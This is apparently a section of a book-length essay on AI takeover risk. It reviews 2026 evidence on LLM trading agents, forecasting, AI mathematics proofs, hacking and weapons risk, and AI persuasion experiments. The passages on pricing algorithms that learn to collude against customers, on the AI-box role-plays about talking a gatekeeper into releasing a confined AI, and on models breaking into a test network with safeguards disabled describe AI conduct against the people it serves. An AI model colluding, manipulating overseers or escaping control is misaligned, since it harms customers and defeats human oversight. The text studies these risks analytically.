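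Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, gave six models news as well as prices and had them trade 56 large American stocks in replays of the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. None of the 91 runs produced a statistically significant alpha, the return left after accounting for market and style exposure. In the median run, that exposure accounted for 78 percent of the return. Wang also swapped the stock in each decision for a random one from the same sector on the same day. The agents ranked at the 54th percentile of these random versions, while an agent without skill would average the 50th. The agents also timed the market badly in 2020, with 69 percent of their money in stocks at the market's peak and 14 percent at its lowest point, so they missed much of the rebound.

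A single run in Wang's test is weak evidence, because a year of returns is so noisy that only an alpha of about 14 percent a year would have been statistically significant. The average alpha over all runs, which is better evidence, was −2.3 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from −4.7 to 0.1 that includes almost no positive values. But Wang tested only small and mid-sized models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Zhu and colleagues tested leading models of spring 2026, but without news, and newer models are now better. Neither study shows what the best models of late 2026 could do with all the information a professional trader has.

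Stronger models may not be much better at beating the market. Mint's *Is AI good at stock-market timing?* reports on a 20-year test in which strategies based on language models mostly failed to beat buying stocks and holding them. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones. Mihai Cucuringu, one of the researchers, says that prices contain so much random variation that a larger model may only find more elaborate patterns in the noise.

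Agents that people use outside research have done no better. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers six months of trading by thousands of agents on two systems. On the system that ran from June to August, most of the trading used simulated money. The agents could not predict the direction of prices on either system.

### Why backtests look better than reality

Many studies report that language models beat the market. Most of them rely on backtests, which run a strategy on past data and can let it use information that was not available at the time.

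Wang uses a simple trading rule to show how a backtest can profit from news that was not yet public. When a headline reports that a company beat profit estimates or raised its outlook, the rule buys the stock for one day. After bad news of the same kind, it bets against the stock. If a company announces good results at 16:05, after trading closes in New York at 16:00, a backtest that matches news to prices by date lets the rule buy at the 16:00 price and collect the jump that follows. With this method, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade on data from 2026, or $32 on a trade of $10,000. When Wang replayed the headlines by publication time and let the rule trade only from the next opening, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade, or $6.70.

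Nearly all of the difference came from 178 headlines that appeared after the market closed. When these headlines were matched by date, trades on them earned an average of 103 basis points each. Together, they earned more than the rule's total profit over 444 trades, so the other 266 trades must have lost an average of about 16 basis points each.

A language model may also have memorised what happened in the period in which it is supposed to be trading. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without showing it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The rank correlation between its guesses and the real moves was 0.69, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25. A backtest on 2022 could therefore reward recall instead of judgement. This hardly happened in Wang's runs, where showing agents real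 names and dates raised returns by only 1.3 percentage points, and the agents with names simply held more stock. Zhu and colleagues found a clearer effect on behaviour. One model recommended a stock as a "defensive blue-chip" when given the company's code, but declined to trade in all 25 trials when the researchers hid the codes and kept the numbers the same.

### Evidence that machines can beat the market

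Computers without any general intelligence have beaten the market for decades. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, which trades on statistical patterns, earned about 66 percent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). By the late 2000s, firms whose algorithms trade in fractions of a second had also taken over most market making, the business of standing ready to buy and sell (Aldridge, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, 2026). These systems show that a machine can outsmart markets, but people designed them for narrow jobs, so they don't show that a general-purpose model can do so by its own judgement.

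Zhu and colleagues compared their ten language models with statistical models they had trained only to trade. The best statistical model returned 87 percent, and its largest fall from a peak was 7 percent, compared with 24 percent for Qwen. The researchers give no selection alpha for the statistical models, so investment styles may explain much of those models' success.

The results for language models are harder to interpret. In July 2026, JPMorgan strategists tested eight AI agents in historical simulations. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026) reports that all eight beat a standard portfolio of 60 percent stocks and 40 percent bonds. The best agent's advantage was 0.7 percentage points a year over 20 years, according to 李's Chinese-language report *AI基金经理更厉害？*. JPMorgan warned that this does not prove AI can consistently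 beat markets. The models' training data may also have included information about those 20 years.

AI models have made large gains in some trading contests with simulated money. On the platform Rallies Arena, ChatGPT gained 77.8 percent in six months, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose about 13 percent, according to the Taiwanese report *AI交易成績驚豔 美國AI模型大勝標普500指數* (吳, 2026). Qwen lost 28 percent in the same contest. These are raw returns, and a few bold bets can produce large gains or large losses. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose simulated account gained 34.5 percent from March to August 2026, compared with 14.4 percent for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. But fixed fallback rules ran that account, so its gain is not evidence that language models have good judgement.

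Models do better on narrower tasks. Business Standard describes a test by the investment firm Intelligent Alpha, in which ten models receive company filings, analysts' forecasts and up to ten web searches. In the last quarter of 2025, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68 percent of the time. Such a forecast makes money only if the share price does not already reflect it.

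### Forecasters, prediction markets and bookmakers

AI improved quickly at general forecasting in 2026. In February Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, reported that human professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI matched "superforecasters", the most accurate human forecasters, on its standard set of questions. In September AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, cautions that such tournaments are closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests.

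A model that forecasts as well as the best people may still not beat a market. On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of roughly 30 percent. *FORECASTGYM* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) tested four models on 150 questions from these markets, giving them search results to work with. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The market scored 0.176 and the best of the four models 0.217. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 0.208. None of the betting strategies tested made a significant profit.

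Where the models did much worse than the market, Tao and colleagues attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading. Better search might therefore help more than better reasoning. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models without search on 3,000 Polymarket questions. Four Claude models did only slightly better than a forecaster who gives every question the same average probability, and newer versions did no better than older ones. Companies that specialise in forecasting are working to get their systems more information. Mantic, for example, gives its system paywalled data.

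Bookmakers' odds are just as hard to beat. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models forecast all 104 matches and place virtual bets. The odds had a slightly better Brier score than any of the models. Claude lost 18 percent of the money it staked, and Grok gained 10 percent. Betting the same sum on the favourite in every match would also have gained 10 percent.

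A few specialists report profits. FutureSearch, a forecasting start-up, increased a $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi by 6 percent between June and September. A developer of Preseen, a rival system, turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. If every bet had been fair, the chance of such a gain would have been at most 35 divided by 1.94 million, or about 1 in 55,000, whatever the betting strategy. Luck would therefore be an unlikely explanation for one person picked in advance, but millions of people use these markets, so dozens could do as well by luck, and the public hears about the winners.

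Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* relays a stronger claim, that FutureSearch was beating the stock market by 25 percent with a market-neutral portfolio, whose bets on rising and falling prices cancel out the market's overall movement. That would be the alpha that Wang and Zhu looked for. So far, the claim rests on FutureSearch's own account of its results over a short period.

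It is unclear how much forecasting can still improve. In a 2010 study, prediction markets beat simple statistical formulas by only 3 percent on sports and 6 percent on box office revenue, and co-author Daniel Reeves suspects that most of the remaining error is due to chance. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* objects that sports leagues work hard to keep results unpredictable, and gives about a 70 percent chance that AI will far surpass the best humans. For gaining power, it is more useful to predict what would happen *if* someone took a certain action. AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions in tests in about late 2025. Experts consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought that it still trailed the top human forecasters on them a year later.

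### Algorithms that learn to collude

Algorithms can also take money from people without outsmarting a market. Two sellers both do well if they keep their prices high, although either could gain for a while by undercutting the other. In most countries, managers who agree to keep prices high break the law. Pricing algorithms can keep prices high without any agreement or instruction, because each learns that if it cuts its price, the other will too.

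Suppose that each seller earns 10 a week while prices stay high and 7 a week in a price war, and that a seller who undercuts earns 15 in the one week before the war starts. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value of a dollar next week compared with a dollar now. Keeping prices high pays if

10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 7δ / (1 − δ),

which is true when δ is at least 5/8. Sellers who care enough about the future will therefore collude, and impatient ones will not.

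In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs discover how to collude by trial and error. Sara Fish and colleagues later found the same in language models. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the sellers differ, as they usually do in real markets. The table gives its results as updated in January 2026.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
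|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data than the other | 7% |
| A language model and a simple learning program | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

Collusion weakened under most of these differences and nearly disappeared with five sellers. It persisted when the models differed in size, because the smaller model followed the larger one. These markets were simulated, but there is similar evidence from real ones. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that German petrol stations raised their margins only where all the local competitors had adopted pricing algorithms. Protection against collusion therefore depends on variety among sellers, and would be lost if they all bought the same model from the same supplier.

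Trading programs can also learn to cooperate. In simulated stock markets, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that the programs learned to hold back from trading on their information, which kept their joint profits high and made prices less informative. Nobody instructed the programs in any of these experiments to cooperate against their customers or other traders, and none of them needed superhuman intelligence to do it.

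### What an edge in markets is worth

If a machine did learn to beat the market, its advantage would shrink with use, because its large purchases would drive up the prices it paid and rivals would copy what worked. Aldridge describes how this happened with trading speed, as every firm had to buy faster equipment to avoid losing to the others and competition eliminated the gains. The same may happen with forecasting. Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are the quickest to buy AI forecasts and that AI will soon dominate the prediction markets. A new machine would then have to beat prices that already reflect other machines' forecasts.

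A machine far ahead of its rivals could still earn a lot before they caught up, and outsiders might not notice. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that once such strategies work, "you will not hear about it for a while". The best private systems are therefore probably more capable than results from public contests suggest, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

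The rest of the argument does not depend much on this claim. A machine could get money by doing paid work or by stealing it, and neither requires better judgement than the market's. Failure to beat the market is also weak evidence that a machine would fail in other fields. A trader competes against the pooled knowledge of everyone else, and chance hides most of the skill in the data. A scientific problem does not get harder because other people are trying to solve it, and someone who wants to persuade an official has to outwit only one person.

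## Out-inventing researchers and building new weapons

"Out-inventing human researchers" is second on Hawking and colleagues' list. An inventor has to solve problems that other experts could not, choose problems that matter, and turn the solutions into things that work. In 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for generations. There is much less evidence that they can choose problems that matter or build things outside software.

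### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven "Millennium Prize Problems". One is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow under these equations always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that the speed at some point grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can do that, so the equations would stop describing real fluids at a blowup.

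On 1 September 2026 staff at OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set a new, unreleased model to work on all the open ones, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Copies of the model worked as agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. For the Navier–Stokes problem, staff asked some groups to prove that fluid flows stay smooth and others to prove that some blow up. They also set easier problems, and about 100 agents took 50 hours to find a blowup in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

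About 10,000 agents found a proof in 88 hours. In their solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up without limit, while its energy stays finite. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, they did about 100 years of continuous work in under four days.

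The result drew heavily on human work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already shown how to build a blowup from an infinite series of layers, each of which is a well-behaved solution. But their combined layers needed a rough outside force, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The AI found the missing step. Quanta Magazine also reports a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and several AI models, suggested that OpenAI had benefited from their work. OpenAI denies seeing their work but cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, a blowup with no outside force.

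### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … and extends to complex numbers s. The hypothesis states that apart from the negative even integers, every s at which the function equals zero has real part 1/2. These zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given value differs from the standard estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

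Alpöge worked on the problem with an internal version of Claude for about six weeks. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge directed the search towards certain approaches, and Claude proposed and developed the arguments. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude "far outpaced" Alpöge towards the end, and that Alpöge admits to a limited command of some of the mathematics in the proof.

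Alpöge published the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code. The groups behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it a day later. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they ran several independent checking programs on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. They also confirmed that the statement proved was the Riemann hypothesis and not a similar statement. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify it, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that mathematicians know the proof is correct but "don't know what the proof is".

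Few people expected this so soon. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that superforecasters had given a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. But humans may have been able to solve the problem without AI. Months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown other mathematicians a 900-page draft proof he wrote without AI, and they are still working through it.

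### Four thousand problems

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is better evidence of general ability than a single famous proof, which could result from luck or from enormous spending on one problem. The company gave one model about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) quotes an instruction to resolve the problem fully even if it was "open". The model produced 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, about 9 percent of the total, and used roughly three hours of computing for each solution. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. None of the three had a Lean proof, and the Xena Project, a blog on computer-checked mathematics, found Lean code for only about 45 percent of the papers.

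One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in computer science. The conjecture concerns long lists of equations, each of which fixes the difference between two unknowns modulo a large prime number. It says that even when some choice of values satisfies 99 percent of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1 percent is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a huge family of scheduling, routing and packing problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof therefore limits how well any fast program can approximate the best answer to many practical problems, unless fast methods exist for that whole family.

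Later in October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle around. Mathematicians had proved the Kakeya conjecture only in up to three dimensions, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) notes, and the new proof covers any number of dimensions.

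Sceptics reply that many of these problems only looked hard. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that specialists may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for difficulty, so easy solutions can go unnoticed. Others complain that the models reuse human ideas without credit. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University accuses OpenAI of effectively plagiarising his research in a paper on packing balls in high dimensions, one of ten results the company released in August.

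Both complaints fit some of the evidence. Researchers have found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. But the Unique Games proof has a new kind of code at its centre, which the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz found after spending weeks studying it. She had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Her husband, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), quotes her first reaction in *Podcast about the Topic* as "some alien craziness". Even a machine that only combined known ideas would be out-inventing the experts if it did so better than any of them.

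### Choosing problems, and the Fields medallists' objection

People chose the 4,000 problems and decided to move agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. The economist Joshua Gans, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, says nobody can yet show that AI is better than humans at making conjectures. It is also unclear whether AI can build theories, the frameworks of new concepts that make whole groups of problems easier. Many mathematicians had assumed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need a new theory. James Maynard of Oxford says it is too early to tell whether Claude's proof contains one.

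On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration against the AI companies' race to solve famous problems. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) quotes them as writing that "solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for understanding and insight. According to 第一财经's Chinese-language report *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), they argue that famous problems are useful landmarks because solving them has usually required new ideas. Other mathematicians then spend years simplifying those ideas until students can learn them. If companies use solved problems as a score, they may quickly establish what is true or false while the ideas and the training of young mathematicians suffer.

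Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, takes up thousands of pages written over decades, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb.

The medallists' objection was about mathematics, and it does little to reduce the fear of being overpowered. Someone who wants to break a code needs a method that works, whether or not it brings insight. If anything, results that only machines can follow make people more dependent on machines. The objection would be reassuring if machines that solved problems without understanding them soon stopped making progress, because later problems needed theories they could not build. The results of 2026 show no such limit so far, although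 the model failed on about nine in ten of the problems it tried, and the most famous question in computer science, whether P equals NP, is still open.

Mathematical skill also may not carry over to other tasks. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. Understanding AI replies that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Timothy Gowers, a medallist who did not sign the declaration, guesses in Mint's *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems* that a model capable of the Navier–Stokes proof will be capable of many other things. How far the skill carries over probably depends on how easily people or programs can check the work.

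### Why mathematics and software came first

Cheap checking makes reinforcement learning work well, and after training it also makes failure nearly free. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem would have about a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 10,000 attempts. An automatic checker could pick out a single correct answer, but without a checker, somebody would have to find it among 9,999 wrong answers that might look just as convincing.

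Lean is such a checker. A small part of it, called the kernel, tests each step of a proof against basic axioms. Programmers have written kernels in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. People still have to make sure that the Lean statement is the one they meant, and they should check that the written explanation matches the code. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and colleagues found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the accompanying paper, although Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. Programmers can check software almost as easily by running tests.

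Results come more slowly in laboratory science. Rentosertib, a drug against scarring of the lungs, is one of the most advanced medicines found with AI. Insilico Medicine's software helped choose the protein to block and the molecule to block it, and the company had a candidate drug by early 2021, after about 18 months. In a later trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four more years if all goes well. Testing will then have taken eight or nine years, and software can't speed up the disease to show sooner whether a drug is working. Even an instant design would have shortened the whole process by only about 18 months.

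AI can still speed up science by reducing the number of experiments needed. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so a machine that picked better candidates would save many years of work. AlphaFold, a DeepMind system, can predict within minutes the shapes of many proteins, which a laboratory would take months to measure. It learned from well over 100,000 structures that scientists had measured across several decades, and few fields have collected data of that quality.

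The mathematical results have also had little practical use so far. Multiplying matrices takes up much of the world's computing, and one of the October papers reduced the best known exponent for it from about 2.37 to 2.25. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the new method would take about a third as many steps if the two methods were otherwise alike. But it has a large fixed overhead, and nobody has found a case in which it is faster in practice.

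### Weapons that people cannot understand

Victims have often been unable to explain what was harming them, which makes the idea of weapons that people "cannot even understand" more plausible. Smallpox killed a large part of the population of the Aztec capital in 1520, centuries before anyone knew what a virus was. Stuxnet, a computer program discovered in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site until many broke. The operators' screens showed normal readings, so the staff could see that machines were failing but not why.

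Such ignorance is usually temporary. Specialists reverse-engineered Stuxnet within months, and programmers can normally understand a software flaw once somebody points it out. A weapon that experts could not understand even with its plans would be worse. The Riemann proof is a harmless example of something that works but that no person yet understands. The makers of such a weapon might not understand it either, and if it were a physical device, they would have no equivalent of Lean for checking what it would do.

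Cryptography is the most direct way to turn mathematics into a weapon. Someone with a fast method for factoring large numbers could read much of the world's encrypted traffic without the victims noticing. Cryptography was conspicuously missing from OpenAI's October release. Aaronson has heard from unnamed sources that AI companies have discreetly begun testing whether their newest models can break important codes.

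### A test on a simulated company

Hacking has the same advantage as mathematics, because an intruder learns at once whether a method works. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The institute had secured the network and had not deliberately planted a way in, and both models did original security research to break in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

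GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per run, so $1 million would pay for about 6,000 runs. Companies typically pay human specialists thousands of dollars to test a network's defences.

The test favoured the attacker because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company may have staff and software that watch for intruders and shut them out, so the test shows that the models can break in, but not that they could do so unnoticed. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that normally block such requests, so ordinary customers would find it harder to use the models this way. But safeguards that run on the AI company's servers would not stop a thief who had copied the model. The institute says the result supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk. In July, a Claude model had attacked a real software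 project during another of the institute's tests.

### Materials, testing and defence

A computer program used as a weapon costs almost nothing to copy, but most other weapons need factories. Physicists understood the basis of the atomic bomb by 1939. The United States then employed more than 100,000 people to build it, and spent most of the money on producing uranium and plutonium. A cleverer designer could have saved some of that work but would still have needed those materials.

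Designers also have to find out whether a weapon works. American scientists tested their plutonium bomb in the desert before using it, but they were so sure of the simpler uranium design that they used it on Hiroshima without a full test. A machine that was very good at theory might likewise skip some tests, but only where the existing theory and data were good enough.

AI has already designed possible chemical weapons. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, reported that their drug-design program had proposed 40,000 potentially deadly molecules in less than six hours when they asked it for toxic ones. The researchers made none of the molecules, so nobody knows how many are as poisonous as predicted or how many can be manufactured.

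Biological weapons cause more concern because living agents can multiply, so an attacker might need less material. AI could reduce the expertise an attacker needs, but it cannot replace suitable equipment, practical laboratory skill or reliable testing. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the 1990s, but its attempts at biological attacks failed. An attacker also risks discovery while buying supplies, though unlike a drug company they would not wait for a regulator's approval.

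Physical limits protect people less when computers control physical equipment. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand. Restoring power would be harder in a system with no manual controls left.

Defenders can use AI too. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and repaired 43 of them. A software company can also run the newest model on its own code before attackers can. But a repair protects only the users who install it. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack disabled computers in hospitals across England, two months after Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw that the attack exploited.

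People can sometimes defend themselves against a weapon they don't understand. In 1377 the port of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, began to isolate travellers from places with plague, more than 500 years before scientists identified the bacterium that causes it. A company can disconnect its computers before anyone knows how an intruder got in. Disconnecting them works only if somebody notices the attack in time and the company can manage without the computers.

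## Out-manipulating leaders and the public

A machine that could talk people out of disconnecting it would not need to defeat them. "Out-manipulating human leaders" comes third on Hawking and colleagues' list. A machine without a body could manipulate people into signing contracts, moving equipment or changing laws for it. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, counts politics and persuasion among the advantages that AI systems would have in a takeover.

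Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, quotes a 2023 prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. By 2026 AI had beaten skilled human persuaders in experiments, but there is little sign so far that it has changed many minds elsewhere.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

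Writers differ on whether "persuasion" includes manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and "manipulation" for bypassing that process by deceiving them. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) uses "persuasion" for both, because a person or an AI told to change someone's opinion will probably mix honest and dishonest methods. Most experiments measure persuasion in this wider sense. They record how far an opinion moved, and only some check whether the reasons were true.

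Deception means deliberately causing someone to believe something false, but people can also be manipulated without false statements. Suppose an adviser wants a minister to cancel an inspection. Showing that inspections cost more than they save would be honest persuasion, while forging a report would be deception. The adviser could also manipulate the minister without lying, by raising the matter late at night, when the minister is exhausted, and dwelling on how much a rival would enjoy the delay.

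### The AI-box role-plays

Vinge's idea that a locked-up machine could persuade people to release it sounded far-fetched to many people. In 2002 one doubter told Yudkowsky that no argument could make them release such a machine, and Yudkowsky proposed a role-play to test this. Yudkowsky played the AI and the doubter played its gatekeeper. They exchanged text messages for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper could win by refusing to release the AI until the time was up. Under the rules, Yudkowsky could not offer real money or any other reward outside the game, and both players had to keep the conversation secret and announce only the result.

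The first two gatekeepers let the AI out. Yudkowsky later played three more games with thousands of dollars at stake. He won one, lost two, and then stopped. The argument from these games is that if a human can sometimes persuade a gatekeeper in two hours of typing, a much more intelligent machine should do it more reliably.

Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret so that readers could not dismiss whatever had worked by saying they would have answered differently. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking why the gatekeepers gave in. They might have met an argument that would work on a real guard, or they might have conceded because a win for the AI would draw attention to a danger that both players took seriously. The rules discouraged conceding for that reason, but outsiders cannot rule it out. Conceding also released nothing dangerous, and five games with volunteers interested in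 the subject are a tiny sample. The role-plays show little more than that people can be wrong when they confidently predict they would resist.

A real guard would be under orders and have colleagues to consult, but might also talk to the AI every day for months. Most AI companies no longer keep their models isolated, and connect them to the internet because customers want agents that can use it.

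### Machines against champion debaters

Researchers have since measured AI persuasion openly. The largest comparison with skilled humans is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. The team, from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and other institutions, first released the results in June.

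In the first three experiments, each paid volunteer rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell volunteers which they were talking to. They compared the ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and included four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also ran a tournament with 1,154 entrants to find naturally persuasive people, and hired canvassers from a fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The table gives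 the results in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for the second experiment, and the lead in the last row is over their results in it. They spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by only about one point, which could be chance.

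AI was also more persuasive on average than any single human persuader was estimated to be. Among volunteers who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans.

In the fourth experiment, each volunteer had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years got volunteers to give about 7 pence more than the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 got them to give about 21 pence more. Claude's effect was about three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 12 pence. The gap of about 15 pence is more certain. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that giving away a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence about larger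 donations.

### Why the machines won

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6 points.

Differences in persuasiveness probably come from the number of factual claims made. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one made about 12. The number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasiveness across the groups of humans and machines. It is unclear whether each claim adds to the effect or whether a longer list is just more likely to include the one argument that persuades a given person.

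These results should lower the fear that machines have found a secret way to influence people, since none of them required unusual insight into the other person. The advantage might also shrink in speech, because people talk at about 150 words a minute, more than four times as fast as the debaters typed, and nobody can take in 300 spoken words in a second. The researchers had also disabled copying and pasting, which could have let a human team narrow the gap with prepared answers. But a machine doesn't have to slow down in text, and a great deal of business and politics takes place in text.

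The number of facts may not fully explain how persuasive AI is. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that prompting models to use plenty of information made Claude slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13. They also found that human campaign videos raised support for a proposal about college fees for illegal immigrants by 13.5 points, while conversations with AI raised it by 20.3.

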